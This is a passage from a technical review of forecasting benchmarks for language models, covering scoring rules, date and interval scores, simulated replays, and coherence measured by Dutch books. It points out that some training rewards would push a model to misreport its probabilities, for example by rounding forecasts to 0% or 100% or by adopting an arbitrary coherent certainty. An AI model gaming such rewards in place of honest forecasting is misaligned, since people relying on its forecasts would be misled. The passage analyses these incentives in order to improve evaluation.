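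Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of score does not affect their ranking, because the models keep the same order under the Brier and log scores. They print rescored results for two models, GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, and the gap between them grows from 11.0 points under absolute error to 13.4 under a rescaled Brier score and 19.6 under a rescaled log score. Their reply is a reasonable defense of this leaderboard, but it depends on how these models answered. If two models had the same knowledge, but one reported its probabilities honestly and the other rounded every answer to 0% or 100%, their order would reverse between absolute error and the Brier score. On events with a probability of 70%, absolute error gives the honest model 58 points and the rounding model 70, but the honest model has the lower Brier penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

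Training would be expected to produce such a swap. In the earlier example of four rollouts that forecast 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on questions of which 70% end in "yes", absolute error gives the highest average reward to the 80% rollout rather than the 70% one. Once 80% is common, a forecast of 90% earns a higher reward still, and the model's forecasts keep rising until they reach 100%.

### Dates given as single answers

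For dates, Wang and colleagues ask the model for a single day for each event. They sort the events by true date into three periods of about 30 days after the cutoff. If an answer is wrong by $\Delta$ days, they mark a band of $\Delta$ days on either side of the true date, drop any part outside the period, and divide the remaining length by 30 to get the penalty. If the true date is in the middle of a period, an error of 5 days has a penalty of 10/30, or about 0.33.

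Without the cut at the edges, small errors would have a penalty proportional to their size, and the best answer would usually be the median date. The cut reduces the penalty for errors when the true date is near the edge of a period. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening on day 28 and a 40% chance on day 15. Day 28 is both the median and the most likely date. But an error of 13 days has a penalty of 0.87 if the true date is day 15 and only 0.50 if it is day 28. Answering "day 28" therefore has an expected penalty of 0.35, and answering "day 15" has one of 0.30, so the less likely date is the better answer. The score also gives more weight to earlier true dates, which favors day 15 further. Like other weights that depend on the outcome, these affect which answer is best for the forecaster.

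Selection also distorts the date score, which counts only the 2,776 of 3,112 events that happened within 90 days of the cutoff. A model that predicts a court ruling may take a year scores better by naming an earlier date, because the score excludes cases in which the ruling comes late. The score therefore elicits roughly a median date for events that are certain to happen within three months. It does not reward accurate estimates of how uncertain the date is.

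The central guesses are still informative. GPT-5.5 scored 74.6, compared with about 50 for a forecaster who knows the right period and always names its midpoint. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.0 on dates, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 67.3, although Gemini was far ahead on probabilities (73.9 to 62.5).

The benchmark's existing questions could be used to build a better date score. Almost half of its yes-or-no questions ask whether the same event will happen within windows that grow from 7 to 90 days. If all the windows start at the cutoff, the answers give the forecast probability that the event will have happened by each deadline. Adding up their Brier scores, each weighted by the time between deadlines, would approximate the cut-off CRPS. These questions were also the hardest. Leaving them out raised the six models' average score by 7.2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to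 the models' tendency to expect that whatever is in the news will continue.

### Intervals for quantities

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models to predict amounts, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. For each of 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, the model had to give a lower and an upper bound that would contain the answer with 90% probability. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025.

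No model's intervals contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last at 61.5%. If its guesses were centered correctly and its errors followed a normal distribution, a model with 75% coverage would need intervals about 43% wider to reach 90%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without stating a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

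Some of the questions seem to test search more than forecasting. One asks how much annual climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which they had already set at 300 billion dollars in November 2024. A model that finds the figure is right to give a very narrow interval, so easy questions like this may hide even lower coverage on the uncertain ones.

Counting coverage is a useful diagnostic but a bad reward. A model could reach exactly 90% by giving an unlimited range on nine questions out of ten and an absurd range on the tenth. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use an interval score, computed on logarithms so that questions about millions don't swamp questions about percentages. For bounds $l$ and $u$ and an answer $y$, the penalty is

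$$\ln\frac{u}{l} \;+\; 20\,\ln\frac{l}{y}\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} \;+\; 20\,\ln\frac{y}{u}\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The first term grows with the width of the interval, and the others apply when the answer falls outside it. Raising the upper bound by 1% always adds about 0.01 to the first term, and it subtracts about 0.20 from the penalty for a miss if the answer lies above the bound. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of an answer above the bound exceeds 5%, so the best upper bound is the 95th percentile. By the same argument, the best lower bound is the 5th percentile.

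For the dockworkers' strike, an interval from 1 to 4 billion dollars has a penalty of 1.4 if it contains the loss and 15.2 if the loss is 8 billion. An interval from 0.5 to 10 billion has a penalty of 3.0 in both cases. Under coverage, the first interval's miss would count the same whether the loss were 4.1 billion or 400 billion.

The two measures also rank models differently. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but contained only 68% of the answers, which means many of the intervals were in the wrong place.

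Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the interval score as a training reward. It is proper for the two bounds, but it gives the same score to forecasts that share those bounds and differ inside them. The score also uses a logarithm, which is undefined at zero, so it can't be computed for the cost of a strike that never happens. The bounds, like other quantiles, also don't show how outcomes depend on each other. Perfect 90% intervals for a strike's date and cost will contain both outcomes anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how the two are related.

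### Forecasts that must respect a text

The benchmark Context is Key tests whether a forecaster can use written information that past numbers do not contain, such as notice of a plant shutdown. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 71 tasks, each of which has five versions. The forecaster receives a text and the history of a time series. In the paper's experiments, it produced 25 possible continuations of the series. In 14 of the tasks, the text imposes an explicit numerical constraint.

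The score is a weighted CRPS that gives separate weight to a region of interest, the part of the series that the text bears on, and adds a penalty for continuations that break the constraint. Both additions can be compatible with honest forecasting. The region is determined by the text and not by the outcome, so weighting it is as safe as giving more weight to large ports. If the constraint is certain to hold, an honest forecast never breaks it and receives no penalty.

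Constraints in real questions are less certain. Suppose a court order forbids dockworkers to strike before June 15, and a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of a strike before then. A penalty on every scenario with an earlier start would push the forecaster to report 0%. The evaluator can keep honest forecasts optimal by treating "days by which the strike broke the order" as one more quantity and scoring its forecast against the outcome with the CRPS. Scenarios with a violation then raise the penalty if the workers obey the order and lower it if they strike early.

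The CRPS part scores each time step separately, so it does not reward getting the dependence between steps right. Nguyen and colleagues leave that dependence to a numerical model, which generates the possible continuations, and use a language model only to choose among them based on the text. This consistently improved on the numerical model alone.

### Conditional answers in replayed worlds

Real events happen once, so a single outcome says little about whether 40% or 60% was the better forecast. Lee and colleagues get around this by forecasting computer simulations. They run a simulated world to a certain point, save it, give the model a written report of its state, and then replay the future 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is its probability $q$, accurate to within about 3 percentage points. They can then score a forecast $f$ by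 its excess Brier score,

$$(f - q)^2,$$

which is the cost of misreporting without the uncertainty of the event itself. If $q$ is 40%, one question is enough to see that a forecast of 60% is worse than one of 40%. With single outcomes, an evaluator would need about 150 such questions to detect the difference four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Even a perfect reasoner could not always reach zero, because the replays start from the complete saved world, while the model receives only the report. The 24 models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, although raising the setting for seven of them changed little on a set of unconditional questions.

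Lee and colleagues tested conditional questions using FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. A model first forecast an event far in the future, such as whether two civilizations would be at war. It then received one fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a civilization had lost three cities, and forecast again. The true answer was how often the event occurred in replays of the game where that fact held. Each of the 400 pairs of question and fact had at least 100 such replays.

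| Forecast | Average excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| Models, before learning the fact | 0.117 |
| Models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
| Best model (o3), after learning the fact | 0.089 |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True unconditional probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

An excess of 0.119 corresponds to a typical error of about 34 percentage points. When the fact shifted the true probability by more than 5 points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The forecasts moved 17 points on average, while the true probabilities moved only 7. The models did not overshoot on every type of question.

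Updating in the right direction can make a forecast less accurate if the first forecast was already too high. Suppose the true chance of a large strike loss is 30%, rising to 40% if the government intervenes. A model that goes from 60% to 80% has updated in the right direction, but its excess Brier score on the conditional question rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The models did worst when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, as when they learned of lost cities and had to forecast the number of cities. Updating raised the excess score by 0.053 on these pairs and lowered it by 0.006 on all others.

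The comparison with the base rate puts the models at a disadvantage, because that baseline uses the results of the other seven games, which the models never saw. The last row of the table is more informative. It shows that a forecaster who knew the ordinary probability and ignored the news would have beaten every model by a wide margin. Most of the models' error in this test therefore came from their initial forecasts, and a smaller part came from poor updating.

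Replays could also improve training. If the reward is $-(f-q)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $q$ is the true probability, the rollout closest to $q$ gets the highest reward on every question, not just on average over many. The same replays contain the joint distribution of everything in the simulated world, so a developer could also use them to reward correct forecasts of dependence. Lee and colleagues propose training on simulated worlds, but nobody knows yet whether the skills would carry over to real events.

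### Quantities with and without an intervention

For quantities in FreeCiv, the range from a model's 5th to its 95th percentile should contain 90% of the replays, but the models' ranges contained between 22% and 77%. As with the news questions, Lee and colleagues caution that the intervals may be in the wrong place as well as too narrow. Forecasts made 150 turns ahead give direct evidence of misplacement. Outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 56% of the time instead of the expected 25%, because the models underestimated how much the civilizations would grow. On historical measles counts in US states, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time. Widening such forecasts equally in both directions would improve coverage but would not correct their main error, which is that they are too low.

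The vaccination questions test the other reading of a conditional, in which someone intervenes. Each concerns one of four simulated epidemics in a population of 5,000. The model reads a report on the disease and the first 20 days, then forecasts how many more people will catch it by day 40 or day 60. In some versions, a quarter, half or 90% of the population is vaccinated on day 21, which cuts their risk of infection per exposure by 95%. The table shows results for day 40, averaged over the four epidemics.

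| Share vaccinated | Typical new infections (median) | Models' average excess CRPS, in people | Excess as a share of new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,914 | 272 | 14% |
| 25% | 1,240 | 239 | 19% |
| 50% | 706 | 142 | 20% |
| 90% | 149 | 78 | 52% |

All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 of them did better than they would have by repeating their own forecast for the unvaccinated population, so they clearly took the vaccine into account. But their errors did not shrink as fast as the epidemics did, and at 90% coverage the average error was half the size of the epidemic.

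These scores mix two skills, forecasting the epidemic and forecasting the vaccine's effect. Even without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that uses only the numbers in the report. To isolate the vaccine's effect, an evaluator could ask for the number of infections prevented and score the answer against pairs of replays that differ only in the vaccine. The task is easier than predicting what government intervention would do to a strike, because the report states how the disease spreads and how well the vaccine works.

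### Coherence, measured as a guaranteed profit

Researchers can test a model's coherence without outcomes or replays. If a model assigns a strike a 60% chance of starting by June 30 and a 50% chance of starting by July 31, at least one answer is wrong whatever happens. In 2025 Daniel Paleka and coauthors proposed consistency checks for such pairs and small groups of questions. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it, and found that models with more consistent answers also tend to be more accurate.

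Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar extend this idea in *Dutch Books for Language Models* from selected checks to everything that the laws of probability imply about a fixed set of events. They treat each stated probability $p_i$ as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if event $E_i$ happens. A bettor can buy or sell tickets, up to one in total. The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

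$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \;\; \min_{\omega} \;\; \sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{\omega \in E_i\} - p_i\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of tickets bought on event $i$ (negative for tickets sold), and $\omega$ runs over all possible outcomes. The profit is zero exactly when some joint distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

One model gave a stock's next daily return a probability of 0.4000 of falling between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 of falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 of falling between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one pays 0.2611 and collects 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the payout from the winning narrow ticket covers what the bettor owes on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays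 out, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 in either case.

The profit is also the smallest amount by which the worst answer must change to make the whole set coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes the example coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of stock and day, with each question in a separate session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral, at least one probability in a typical set was off by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. This correlation does not show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, since stronger models are probably better at both. Some of the models may also have seen the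 stock returns in training, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

Adding joint questions made GPT-OSS-120B's results worse. For two stocks, adding the 16 joint events ("stock A falls in this range and stock B in that one") raised the model's profit by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this measure, so part of the rise could come from the number of questions alone. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared linked sets, in which the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, with sets of equal size in which they did not. The profit was still 0.0010 higher in the linked sets. For one stock on two different days, the difference was 0.0021.

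An irrelevant remark by the user, such as mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, could increase incoherence tenfold. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. A developer who wants a coherent joint forecast of a strike should therefore ask for the whole grid at once rather than for each cell in a separate session.

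### Repairing incoherent answers

Replacing a set of incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones is guaranteed to improve their total Brier score. In the stock example, this adjustment lowers the total for the three probabilities by 0.0004 whichever outcome occurs. The gain is small because the inconsistency was small, and it is guaranteed only for the total.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which making forecasts coherent reduces their total error but makes one of them worse. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The nearest coherent answers are 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first answer, which was right, is now wrong, so someone who cares only about that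 question is worse off.

Yuan and colleagues' solution is to look at the reasons behind the answers. For each question in a test set from ForecastBench, they had a language model write related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and gave new probabilities. They trained this smaller model on a combination of the Brier score, a penalty for inconsistency and a penalty for moving away from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

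| Method | Brier score | Violations of probabilities summing to one | Violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads all the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The numbers are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's gain in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that the related questions helped mostly by adding evidence, and less by exposing contradictions. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question produced about two-thirds of the gain, which fits that explanation.

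### Why coherence alone would be a poor reward

Developers can measure coherence without knowing outcomes, so they could compute it for any number of questions about the future, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest their measure as a possible training reward. The danger is that a model could earn this reward without forecasting accurately. The forecasts in the last row of the table were perfectly coherent but less accurate than the originals. In an extreme case, a model could be certain of one arbitrary outcome, such as a strike that begins on June 17 and costs exactly 2 billion dollars. It would answer every related question with 0% or 100%, and its answers would never conflict, so nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them.

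Rewarding coherence would also not teach a model how outcomes depend on each other. In the two-by-two table of June starts and large losses, the true forecast, the one that assumes independence, the one that reverses the dependence and the one that is certain both events will happen are all coherent, so a reward for coherence would be the same for all four. The joint Brier score distinguishes them and ranks the certain forecast last, with an expected penalty of 1.20.

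Adding a penalty for incoherence to a proper score is safer. True probabilities are always coherent, so reporting them incurs no penalty and remains optimal. The third part of Yuan and colleagues' training objective lacks this property because, like other drift penalties, it pulls honest answers toward the original forecasts. That makes sense only when those forecasts are good.

Even the safer combination can favor false certainty when a model's answers are noisy. Suppose an event has a probability of 90%, and the model answers separate questions about the event and its opposite. Each answer is right on average but, independently, 10 points too high or too low. This noise adds 0.02 to the expected total of the two Brier scores, the same amount as answering 100% and 0%. But the noisy answers often don't sum to one, so any added penalty for incoherence gives 100% and 0% the better expected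 score.
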